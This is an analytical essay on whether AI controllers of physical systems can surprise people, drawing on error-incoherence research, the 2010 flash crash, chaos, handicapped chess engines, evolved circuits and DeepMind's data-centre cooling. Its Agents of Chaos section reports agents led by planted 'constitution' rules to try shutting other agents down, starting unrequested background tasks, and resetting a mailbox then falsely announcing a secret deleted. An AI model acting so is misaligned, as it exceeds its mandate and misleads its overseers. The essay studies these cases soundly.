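Suppose a heating program should bring a flat to 21 degrees, and engineers run it many times from the same starting conditions. If every run ends at 24 degrees, the bias is 3, the variance is 0 and the average squared error is 9. The incoherence is 0, because the program always makes the same mistake. If half the runs end at 18 degrees and half at 24, the average is 21, so the bias is 0. The average squared error is still 9, but all of it is variance, so the incoherence is 1. If half the runs end at 21 degrees and half at 27, the squared bias and the variance are each 9, so the average squared error is 18 and the incoherence is 0.5.

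The researchers applied versions of this calculation to multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. All were released in 2025, and stronger models have since been released.

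In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This may be partly because hard questions need more reasoning, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning, the longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

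In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they improved sooner at aiming for the right point than at following a long, steady path toward it.

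Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the variance itself falls. If a model's bias² falls from 5 to 1 and its variance from 5 to 3, its incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent, although the model has improved on both measures. The study is therefore no reason to prefer a weaker model for the forty buildings.

It does give the engineers a reason to distrust a short series of successful tests. Suppose that each night's heating schedule has a 1 percent chance of going badly wrong, independently of the others. The program would pass all 20 of its trial runs about 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). Over a year in forty buildings, it would produce 14,600 schedules, and about 146 of them would fail. A consistent error is easier to catch, but only if the tests include the situation that triggers it, and tests of KataGo seem not to have included the rings.

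Combining several attempts also reduces variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias did not change. A heating program can likewise draw up ten schedules and compare them before it acts, but once it has opened a valve, it cannot return the room to its earlier state and try again. The researchers note that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, where errors can accumulate from one step to the next.

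The team concludes that the failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on reasoning length. Every task with a measurable bias had a clear target, and the researchers believe the targets captured what people wanted. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if the objective is badly specified. They did not test why incoherence rises, and none of the tasks involved physical equipment. The design also could not detect a surprise from skill, because an answer better than the official one would count as wrong.

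### When no single program is at fault

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. Staff of the two federal market regulators explained this "flash crash" in a report that September. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume although few lasting buyers had appeared, so the selling program sold faster. For example, if the high-speed programs passed the same contracts around until the volume per minute doubled from 100,000 contracts to 200,000, the selling program would raise its sales from 9,000 contracts per minute to 18,000.

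An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, after which futures prices began to recover. The causes of the crash remain in dispute. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, saying he had contributed to it with orders he meant to cancel. But on the regulators' account, the programs followed their instructions, and none of them had to be intelligent for the crash to happen. Programs in a building could also interact badly, on a smaller scale. A heating program that adds heat when the air is cold and a ventilation program that opens windows when the air is warm could work against each other all winter, even if neither was broken.

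More capable programs can also produce joint behaviour that nobody asked for. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents email accounts, storage, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In one trial, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages and ask a follow-up question each time. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. During that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a background task to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely, neither of which anyone had requested.

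In another trial, Flux's own messages came back to it through the shared channel, and it treated them as messages from a second copy of itself. It began to post its source code publicly so that the two could compare. Ash identified the mistake but did not intervene, and Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. An agent working alone, without a shared channel, could not have made this error.

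Agents can also pass problems to other agents. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server, in a file that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added invented holidays with special rules, and on one of them Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also sent another agent, Jarvis, a link to the file unprompted, which exposed Jarvis to the same hidden instructions.

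Adding a second agent may not prevent mistakes, either. Two agents, Doug and Mira, rightly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But both relied for confirmation on the owner's Discord account, which the email had described as stolen, and each then took the other's agreement as support. The company could make the same mistake if it had two programs check each other's readings from a single thermometer.

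Interaction helped in other cases. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two adapted the method when it failed on Mira's machine. Doug also warned Mira that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt at manipulation, and they agreed on a more cautious policy. These case studies come from an adversarial exercise, so they show that such things can happen, but not how often. People also prompted most of the agents' actions. Several of the failures combine interaction with error, since an agent that accepts rules from a stranger is not behaving as designed. The nine-day conversation is closer to a pure case of interaction.

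### A test for reported surprises

A reader can classify a machine's surprising behavior by comparing the result with the system's objective. The surprise came from skill if the system got closer to its objective than people expected, and from error if it ended up further away. It came from interaction if several systems with no shared objective produced the result together.

Move 37 counts as skill because it helped AlphaGo achieve its objective of winning. Moves 87 to 101 in game four count as error. The flash crash was a surprise from interaction. The selling program did sell its contracts, but the market as a whole had no objective that a crash could advance or hinder.

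The test is useful because a drastic action can easily be mistaken for a clever one. In another case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its own email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option, and announced that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Ash had lost access to its mail. Hardly anyone would have predicted the reset, but by the test it was an error, because it did not delete the email.

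Applying it takes some care. The relevant objective is the one the system actually has, even if its designers wanted something else. The program that locks the entrance halls on cold mornings lowers the heating bill, so the surprise comes from skill, even though it leaves an old man standing in the snow. The system's own estimate of its progress can't replace the result, as KataGo's 99 percent estimate shows. A blunder sometimes turns out well, so a record of many results is better evidence than a single one. It also helps to check who did what. Before the nine-day trial, Flux's owner panicked and shut it down over a seemingly endless exchange with another agent, then learned that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

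Only a surprise from skill supports the comparison with expert play, and Vinge's Principle applies only where the machine is superior. Ash's lost mailbox is evidence that some agents are unsafe with an email account, but it is not evidence for premise 1. The flash crash is not evidence for it either, since a rule about trading volume was enough to produce it. Such cases may justify alarm, but they don't show that machines are becoming too intelligent for people to foresee what they will do.

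An unexpected action can do as much damage when it comes from error or interaction as when it comes from skill, but the remedy differs. Suppose a heating program shuts the valve in an empty flat, and a pipe there freezes, bursts and floods the flat below. If the program kept the tenants warm for a lower bill than anyone had thought possible, it was skilful, and the company must add protecting the pipes to the program's goal. If the program misread a thermometer, the company must repair it. If it responded to a price set by the power company's program, and both programs met their targets, the two companies must change how the programs work together.

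## How the physical world differs from a board game

Premise 2 applies evidence from board games to buildings, roads and power stations by analogy. The analogy holds only if the new case shares whatever produced the result in the old one. AlphaGo won its match, and people could not foresee how. Premise 2 combines these two results, but a building might share the causes of only one of them.

### What made Go learnable

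In Inside Science's *Artificial Intelligence - Friend or Foe?* (2016), Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called playing games "a hugely simple task" with precise rules and said that real intelligence is for surviving in a messy world. The article's own example was that a Go stone will not suddenly turn into a chess piece or a sausage. Mind Matters (2021) quotes Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington, who likewise called games "a very, very unusual thing".

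Physical systems only partly share five features of Go that helped AlphaGo. The rules of Go never change, and both players see every stone. A program can use the rules to calculate exactly what the board will look like after any move. Practice games take few resources, so AlphaGo's developers could take training positions from 30 million separate games of self-play. Every game also ends in a clear win or loss.

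| Feature of Go | Building | Road network | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Physics is fixed, but valves stick and owners replace equipment | Traffic laws exist, but drivers break them | Current obeys exact laws, but lines fail |
| Full information | Only where there are sensors | Detectors miss many vehicles and all intentions | Good at large substations, patchy in homes |
| Perfect simulator | No, only approximations | No, because drivers are hard to model | Good for the flow of current, poor for demand and faults |
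| Millions of cheap trials | One night per night | Each real trial delays or endangers people | Risky on the live system |
| Clear score | Yes for temperature and cost, less so for comfort | Yes for travel time, but people disagree about safety and noise | Yes for balancing supply and demand, but cost and reliability conflict |

Forty buildings supply 14,600 nights of experience a year, so 30 million nights would take more than 2,000 years. The program also cannot replay a night to try something different. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AlphaZero succeeded partly because a game has few legal moves and a program can return to a position and try another one. They also expect learning to become exponentially harder when the reward comes only after a long series of steps, any of which may lead to a dead end. If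 each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, about 60 percent of attempts get through ten steps, but only about 0.6 percent get through a hundred.

Engineers can avoid some of these problems with a simulator. They can model how heat moves through a flat and let the program practise on millions of simulated nights. The program then becomes very good at heating the simulated building. But if the simulator has no tenants who prop doors open, the program may settle on a schedule that works only when doors are closed, and nobody will notice the problem until the real building needs heating in winter.

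These differences make success at Go weak evidence that a program will achieve superhuman control of a building's radiators, though they don't make such control impossible.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Chaos is a more fundamental objection, because it would apply even to a program of unlimited intelligence. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially, even though fixed laws determine everything it does. Jeffrey Heninger worked through an example in March 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI.

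He imagined a simplified pinball machine with three disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is at least 5 cm. The board is flat and has no friction, so the ball never slows down. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

The ball approaches a disk along a line that passes the centre at a distance *b*. It strikes the disk at a point where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, and *b* = *R* sin θ. A second ball travels on a parallel path, a tiny distance d*b* to one side. It strikes the disk where the tilt differs by

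dθ = d*b* / (*R* cos θ).

A ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so a difference of dθ in the tilt makes the two outgoing paths differ by 2dθ. They spread apart for at least the distance *L* before they reach the next disk, and by then the distance between them is at least

2*L* dθ = 2*L* d*b* / (*R* cos θ) ≥ (2*L* / *R*) d*b* = 5 d*b*.

The last step works because cos θ is at most 1. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 5, so *N* bounces multiply it by at least 5^*N*. The table starts from an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom.

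| Bounces | Error (at least) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After twelve bounces the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk may miss it completely. Better equipment cannot extend the forecast much further. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width makes its velocity less certain, which spoils the forecast after a similar number of bounces.

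Greater precision also extends the forecast very little before that limit. If the launcher is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the forecast of the ball's path fails at the fourth bounce. Making the launcher a million times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, delays the failure only until the twelfth. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports a similar result for an even simpler system, a number that changes every second according to the rule *x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁² − 1.9. With an error of one ten-billionth in the starting value, a forecast stayed usable for 49 seconds. Making the error a million times smaller extended this to 74 seconds.

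The weather is the most familiar chaotic system a heating program has to deal with. Simulations of the atmosphere become less accurate than historical averages after about 10 days, according to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023). *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit on local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however good the data. So neither a heating program nor its designers could know in December how hard the wind will blow against a particular wall on 1 February.

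This rules out one kind of story about very intelligent machines. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of deadly factories. Somewhere in such a chain, chaos would prevent any intelligence from predicting the next event, so a machine could not plan the whole chain by prediction alone.

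### Steering without a forecast

Heninger concluded more broadly that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan to do consistently well. Yet he also observed that professional pinball players do very well. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic.

When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the longest reply addressed this point. The commenter argued that control usually consists of avoiding chaos, and that fast reactions, good forecasts and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. In a tokamak, a type of experimental fusion reactor, the hot gas is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone. Fairly simple control systems keep it in place because they react quickly enough.

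Frequent correction can keep a system on course without long-range prediction. If a mechanism measured a pinball's position after every bounce and pushed it back to within 0.1 mm of the intended path, the error would grow to roughly 0.5 mm by the next bounce, and the mechanism would reduce it to 0.1 mm again. The ball could go round a thousand times without anyone having to predict its position twelve bounces ahead. A thermostat similarly keeps a room at 21 degrees through a winter that no meteorologist could have forecast.

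Feedback works only if corrections are frequent enough. If the mechanism corrected the ball only after every fourth bounce, the error would reach about 60 mm in between and the ball would be lost. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their interventions every day. A controller also corrects only what it measures. The heating program has a thermometer in each flat, so it will detect and reverse a drop in temperature. If it has no sensor on the pavement outside, it can't detect or correct the effects of its commands on the people there.

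A program can also do well by using probabilities instead of exact forecasts. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when the next event is not. In the example with the rule *x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁² − 1.9, the value always stays between −2 and 2. Similarly, an engineer can't forecast the temperature on a particular night next January, but can still choose a boiler powerful enough for nearly all January nights. But in some chaotic systems the statistics change unpredictably, and others can settle into different patterns depending on how they start. Traffic might behave in the second way if a motorway close to its capacity can either keep flowing or jam, and then stay that way for hours.

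Chaos therefore limits long plans that depend on exact predictions, but a capable controller can still do a lot without them. Much of running a building depends on correcting errors quickly and estimating probabilities well.

### Skill over days and skill over decades

Barak and Edelman argue from the same unpredictability that superior intelligence gives less of an advantage as plans become longer. Over short periods, a sophisticated forecast is much more accurate than a simple one. Further ahead, both become less accurate, until the sophisticated forecast does no better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive, and doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have a great advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

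Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance tests taken by men who later entered various professions. Doctors scored 7.4 on average and economists 7.0, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7 and mayors 6.2. Yet the chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that jobs with longer horizons depend less on the ability to process information.

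These figures show who gets a job, not what makes someone good at it. AI Impacts suggests another explanation, that chief executives also need qualities such as charisma, and the most charismatic people don't always have the highest test scores. It also argues that good rules of thumb may be hard to find in a chaotic system, so intelligence would still give some advantage. The scores also cover only the human range, and the gap between the doctors and the chief executives is about a third of a standard deviation, so they provide little evidence about a machine far outside that range.

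Even if Barak and Edelman are right, their argument is little reassurance about networked devices. They were arguing against the idea that AI will take control of the world, which would require plans lasting years. They count driving a car as a short-term task, and designing a bridge too, because people can judge the result on its own merits. Heating a flat by eight in the morning is also a short-term task, since even a whole night's schedule covers only a few hours. Barak and Edelman expect machines to outperform people most clearly on short-term tasks.

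Even a small advantage can matter. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* argues that future machines may predict only slightly better than people, but it estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than their opponent 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 percent of games.

### Chess without a queen

In Go and chess, both players start with nearly equal resources. In the physical world, a clever controller may have to work with a small boiler, or people may control far more resources than it does. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested how much material would make up for a lack of skill by removing pieces from the chess program Stockfish 14 before playing against it. He estimated his own rating at about 1100, and Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549. With equal pieces, those ratings would give him about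 one chance in 1.3 million of winning.

| Removed from Stockfish's side | Result for titotal |
|---|---|
| Queen | Lost 1 game out of 10 |
| Two bishops | Won 2 games out of 4 |
| Rook | First draw after about 20 losses, first win about 30 games later |
| Knight | Lost every game |

He avoided obvious blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual point values, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points to 30, a 30 percent advantage. Once both sides have lost their knights and bishops, the score is 27 to 18, a 50 percent advantage. The position also contains fewer opportunities for traps. He concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that intelligence cannot overcome.

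LessWrong readers disputed the experiment in the comments on *When do "brains beat brawn" in chess?*. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so its search does not favor traps that only a weak player would fall into. Its developers also had not prepared it for games that start without a queen. Several commenters predicted that a program designed to exploit human mistakes would do far better.

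Later results supported them. Leela Chess Zero, another chess program, played two matches against grandmasters in 2024 without one of its knights. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), David Navara beat a version with an ordinary network by six wins to two, with two draws. By December the developers had trained a network specially for such handicaps. The program then played better with the same handicap, beating Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, by six wins to one, with seven draws.

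In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem played against this type of program. They started with an extra rook and had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the program won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved at the speed of a game lasting a few minutes and played up to 12 games at once. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, about a thousand points above titotal's. In each game the program lost, its opponent's move accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, was at least 97 percent.

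The time limit also mattered a great deal. The organisers estimate that strong players with an extra rook perform about 600 rating points better in long games than in games of a few minutes. They say that in fast games, a person needs to be close to the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even with an extra queen. That is a much higher standard than titotal's experiment suggested, although his conditions were different. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players of fast chess, lost a match 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook.

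Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the program gave up its queen in return for one of its opponent's knights. The other masters and grandmasters failed to reach an even score, but the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong beat it 20 to 14. titotal's general point therefore still holds, though his figures do not, because they measured a program that was not trying to exploit him. A heating program is limited in the same way, since no schedule will keep forty buildings warm in a hard frost if the boilers have failed.

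The experiments are harder to apply to conflicts between people and machines, titotal's original subject. He acknowledged that the real world has secret information and far more possible strategies than chess. Several readers added that an outmatched agent could hide, make allies or wait, and one pointed out that a chess program has to wait for its opponent to move. A controller of physical devices does not, so it can issue thousands of commands while an engineer is still reading the first alarm.

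### Moves that are on no list

The machine's success looks less certain in the physical world than in Go, but its actions are also harder for people to foresee. A spectator who knows only the rules of Go can list all the legal moves, be certain that the next move is on the list, and know what each move will do to the board.

*Rich domain*, an entry on the vocabulary of AI safety, defines a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. It has too many irregular possibilities for people to search through all the best strategies, and its known workings do not let people easily prove that some event cannot happen. The physical world meets both conditions, while noughts and crosses on paper meets neither. Go meets the first, because nobody can search all its strategies, but largely fails the second, because its rules guarantee that a stone will never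 move to another point.

The calculation in Heninger's pinball essay assumes that the player obeys the rules of pinball. The longest reply to the essay lists ways that someone who cared only about the score might get around them, such as steering a magnetic ball from outside the machine, opening the back to switch on the operator's settings, or gluing false numbers over the display. The mathematics of bouncing balls is correct, but it cannot rule out any of these methods.

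Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot foresee all the strategies available to it. Superior intelligence is the classic reason, but a rich domain can make an agent uncontainable even without it. A program that is less competent than a person overall may search a part of the domain where people rarely look and find something they did not expect. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. Such anecdotes can therefore be evidence that the world is rich without showing that the program is brilliant.

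In the forty buildings, for example, the company might pay for the heating while the tenants pay to charge their cars. The chargers in the underground garage lose some of their power as heat, which rises into the flats above. If the program detected this, it could lower the company's bill by moving most of the charging to the coldest hours of the night, when the tenants' electricity would help warm the building. Engineers who had listed every possible valve schedule would have missed this method, because they had not considered the chargers as a source of heat.

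Every command in this example is ordinary. The engineers know that the program can start a charger at four in the morning, just as a Go player knows that black can place a stone on an empty point. They can list every command the valves, locks and chargers will accept, but not everything those commands might do, because each device affects its surroundings in ways its designers had no reason to consider. If the program could also send emails or place orders over the internet, even the list of commands would be practically endless.

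The engineers would probably understand the charging trick once somebody explained it. Arbital describes a stronger case, in which the agent relies on facts that people do not know. Somebody in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand running river water over its surfaces, but would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because it depends on physics that nobody had yet discovered. A heating program is unlikely to discover new physics, but it might learn a useful pattern in the pipes, the wind and the tenants' habits that the engineers could not recognise in the program's plan.

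A program may not make such discoveries even in a rich environment. One that learned in a simulator without a garage and can only adjust radiator valves will never find the charging trick. The risk of unforeseen methods grows with the number of devices the program can control and how much it learns from the real building.

### A weaker reason to trust the odd move

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a superior agent will do next but confident that it will succeed. In the physical world, observers are still unsure of the agent's next action, but they have less reason to be confident of its success than they do in Go. An odd move by Deep Blue was a bad sign for its opponent, but the engineers should be less sure that a strange heating schedule will work.

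Say they are 90 percent confident that it can handle tonight's conditions. If it can, there is a 5 percent chance that it will issue a schedule this strange. If it cannot, the chance is 50 percent. Once they have seen the schedule, the probability that it comes from skill is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 47 percent.

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that when we have modest doubts about a program's competence, a strange action can be as likely to be a mistake as a brilliant choice.

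Even a brilliant solution can have side effects that the engineers did not foresee. AlphaGo's Move 37 affected only a game of Go, but the charging trick makes most of the cars draw power from the local transformer at the same hour. The program has no sensor on the transformer.

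## What learning machines have done with physical equipment

The charging trick is a made-up example, but engineers have recorded similar real cases since the 1990s. In each, a program used physical equipment to pursue a goal. The cases differ in whether the designers expected the result and whether it mattered.

### A circuit with cells connected to nothing

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer design an electronic circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and 1,800 bits described their settings. As he reports in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), the circuit had to distinguish a signal that repeated about 1,000 times a second from one that repeated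 about 10,000 times a second, by putting out 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A clock to time the input signals would have made the task easy. Each cell on the chip passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds, but the input signals took around a hundred thousand times longer to repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible.

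The computer used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection.

1. It begins with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loads each string onto the chip, plays ten half-second bursts of the two signals in random order, and scores the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two.
3. It copies the best string unchanged into the next generation. It fills the other 49 places by recombining strings, favouring those with high scores, and changing an average of 2.7 bits in each.
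4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new generation.

The number of possible strings, 2^1800, has 542 digits. In 5,000 generations the computer tried about 250,000 of them. At five seconds each, that takes about two weeks.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| First | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for the slow signal, still a copy of the fast one |
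| 2,800 | Correct except for rapid glitches during the fast signal |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by fixing the output of one cell after another at a constant value and checking whether the circuit still performed. Only 32 cells affected performance, and several of those had no connection through which they could have influenced the output. Fixing the output of one such cell badly damaged performance, although no other cell received that output. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not prove it.

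The chip's makers had intended its cells to work with two values, 0 and 1. The genetic algorithm had no information about this, so it kept any arrangement that scored well, including some whose intermediate signals would have looked absurd to a digital designer. Thompson had hoped for something like this, since he ran the experiment to see what would happen if the design could make full use of the silicon's physics. But he could not have drawn the circuit in advance, and even afterwards he was unable to explain it fully.

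The unusual design made the circuit sensitive to temperature and, fairly mildly, to its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees that the chip had experienced during the experiment. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output began to flicker. When he loaded the same settings into a different corner of the chip, the score fell by about 7 percent. Another set of settings from the final generation was almost perfect in the new corner, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

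### An oscillator that was a radio

In 2002 Bird and Layzell described a similar experiment with a stranger outcome in *The Evolved Radio*. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal by itself, at 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell left capacitors out. He gave a genetic algorithm ten transistors and a board of electronic switches that could connect them in any combination.

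Randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate. In early trials Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search had almost nothing to build on. He therefore gave circuits some credit for producing a strong output of any kind, even noise. For frequencies above 60 cycles per second, the score was

score = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|),

where *a* is the strength of the output, *k* is a constant, and *f* is the average frequency over 20 samples. The ratio of the lowest sampled frequency to the highest rewards a steady signal, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly on target.

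Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target. But some circuits with high scores were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory instead of oscillating stably. The metal tracks printed on the circuit board served as the aerial. The 20 samples took only two milliseconds, and the waves were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because it gave them a path to ground. Some genuine oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

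The radio is a case of specification gaming, since it earned a high score without doing what Layzell wanted. He had good reason to give credit for a strong output, because without it the search would probably have produced nothing. By the test for reported surprises, the radio counts as a surprise from skill, because it did well on the objective the program had. The genetic algorithm kept whatever scored well, with no concept of a radio and no plan to build one. The experiment therefore supports Arbital's suggestion that a rich environment can produce strategies nobody foresaw even when the program searching it is not clever. The result was harmless, and ten runs had succeeded anyway.

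### What a simulator leaves out

Thompson and Layzell both scored every circuit on real hardware. A simulator would be safer in many other settings, but it could not have produced either surprising result.

Bird and Layzell explain that whoever writes a simulation has to specify how each influence from the surroundings changes the circuit, and includes only the influences that seem relevant, because otherwise the calculation becomes unmanageable. Hardly anyone simulating ten transistors would include the computer on the next desk, so the simulated circuit would have no radio waves to pick up.

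Thompson explains that a complete model of the inside of the chip would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon. No designer can work with such a model, so engineers divide a circuit into parts and allow the parts to affect one another only in a few approved ways. A simulator built on the same principle can't represent one cell affecting another when the two aren't connected, so it would have treated the cells Thompson found as irrelevant.

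Layzell simulated his genuine oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuit, but the simulated versions did not oscillate. On the real board, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. Simulation worked better once he knew what to look for. After noticing that some circuits worked only with the oscilloscope connected, he added a resistor to the simulation in its place, and the simulated circuit worked.

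A simulated building likewise leaves out whatever its engineers have not thought of, such as the heat from the car chargers. Real trials avoid this problem, but Thompson could run 250,000 of them because each took five seconds and no setting of the cells could damage the chip. Those conditions seldom hold elsewhere, and the operators of a large cooling plant have much less freedom to experiment.

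### Cooling Google's data centres

The closest real counterpart to AlphaGo on the internet of things comes from DeepMind, the company that made AlphaGo. Google began using machine learning to help run its data centres in 2014, the year it bought DeepMind, and DeepMind's researchers joined the work in 2016. The servers produce a great deal of heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. Each piece of equipment affects the others, and the best settings change with the weather and the load.

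*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first joint system, in which a program recommended settings for the cooling plant and people still made the changes. The program used neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently the building would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the program could reject settings that would take the plant outside its limits. In a test at a live data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent.

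The effect on the whole building was smaller. Engineers measure a data centre's efficiency by its power usage effectiveness, which is the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. If the building uses 112 units and the computers use 100 of them, the ratio is 1.12 and the other 12 units are overhead. DeepMind's recommendations reduced the overhead by 15 percent, which in this example would lower it to 10.2 units and the ratio to about 1.10.

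Operators found carrying out the recommendations laborious and asked whether the program could do it for them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that by August 2018 the program was directly controlling cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes it received a snapshot of the plant, predicted the effects of different combinations of actions, and sent back the best permitted combination. In *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018), Mustafa Suleyman, then DeepMind's head of applied AI, said that as far as the company knew, nobody had deployed an autonomous industrial control system at this scale before.

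Over its first nine months, the program's improvement on past performance rose from 12 percent to about 30 percent. These figures measure energy per unit of cooling, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 40 percent. DeepMind had also restricted the program to a narrower range of settings for safety, accepting smaller savings.

The program's methods surprised the people who ran the plant. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed that it had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The earlier recommendations had taught operators to spread the cooling load over more machines.

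These were surprises from skill, since they brought the program closer to its goal than its operators had expected. They also mattered, because they saved energy. But they were much less mysterious than move 37, since an operator who hears about the colder water can quickly understand why it helps.

The surprises also stayed within boundaries that people had set. The program discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against a list of constraints from the operators. The local control system then checked the instructions against its own constraints. If the program broke a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return the plant to its ordinary rules at any time. Gamble and Gao describe the system as safe and dependable, but this is the developer's own assessment after only months, and they do not say how often the safeguards intervened.

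Reviewers disagree about whether this was reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that AlphaGo used. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) says it was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not use the label without confirmation from a public primary source, because the program may instead have used predictive control, which chooses actions with a model of their effects. Under either method, a program that searches billions of combinations can find one that its operators had not considered, so the label makes little difference to whether the program can surprise them.

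### Nine percent and thirteen percent

The best-documented trials took place outside Google's own buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls. One version of a program controlled the cooling of several buildings on a university campus, and another controlled the cooling of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The second site resembles the imaginary company's forty buildings.

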